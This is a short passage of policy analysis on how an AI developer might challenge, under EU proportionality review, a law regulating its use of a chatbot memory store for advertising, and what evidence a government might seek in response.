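In Europe, a developer would more likely argue that the law was disproportionate. EU courts ask whether a less burdensome measure would achieve the same aim, and a developer could point to experiments in which personal information made political persuasion only about 5% stronger. It could also argue that a ban on payment for sales would do more, without affecting the memory store. A government would want evidence from real purchases to answer these arguments, so it might first seek the power to make OpenAI test its advertising with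 memory switched off, and only later the power to order the sale of the memory store.
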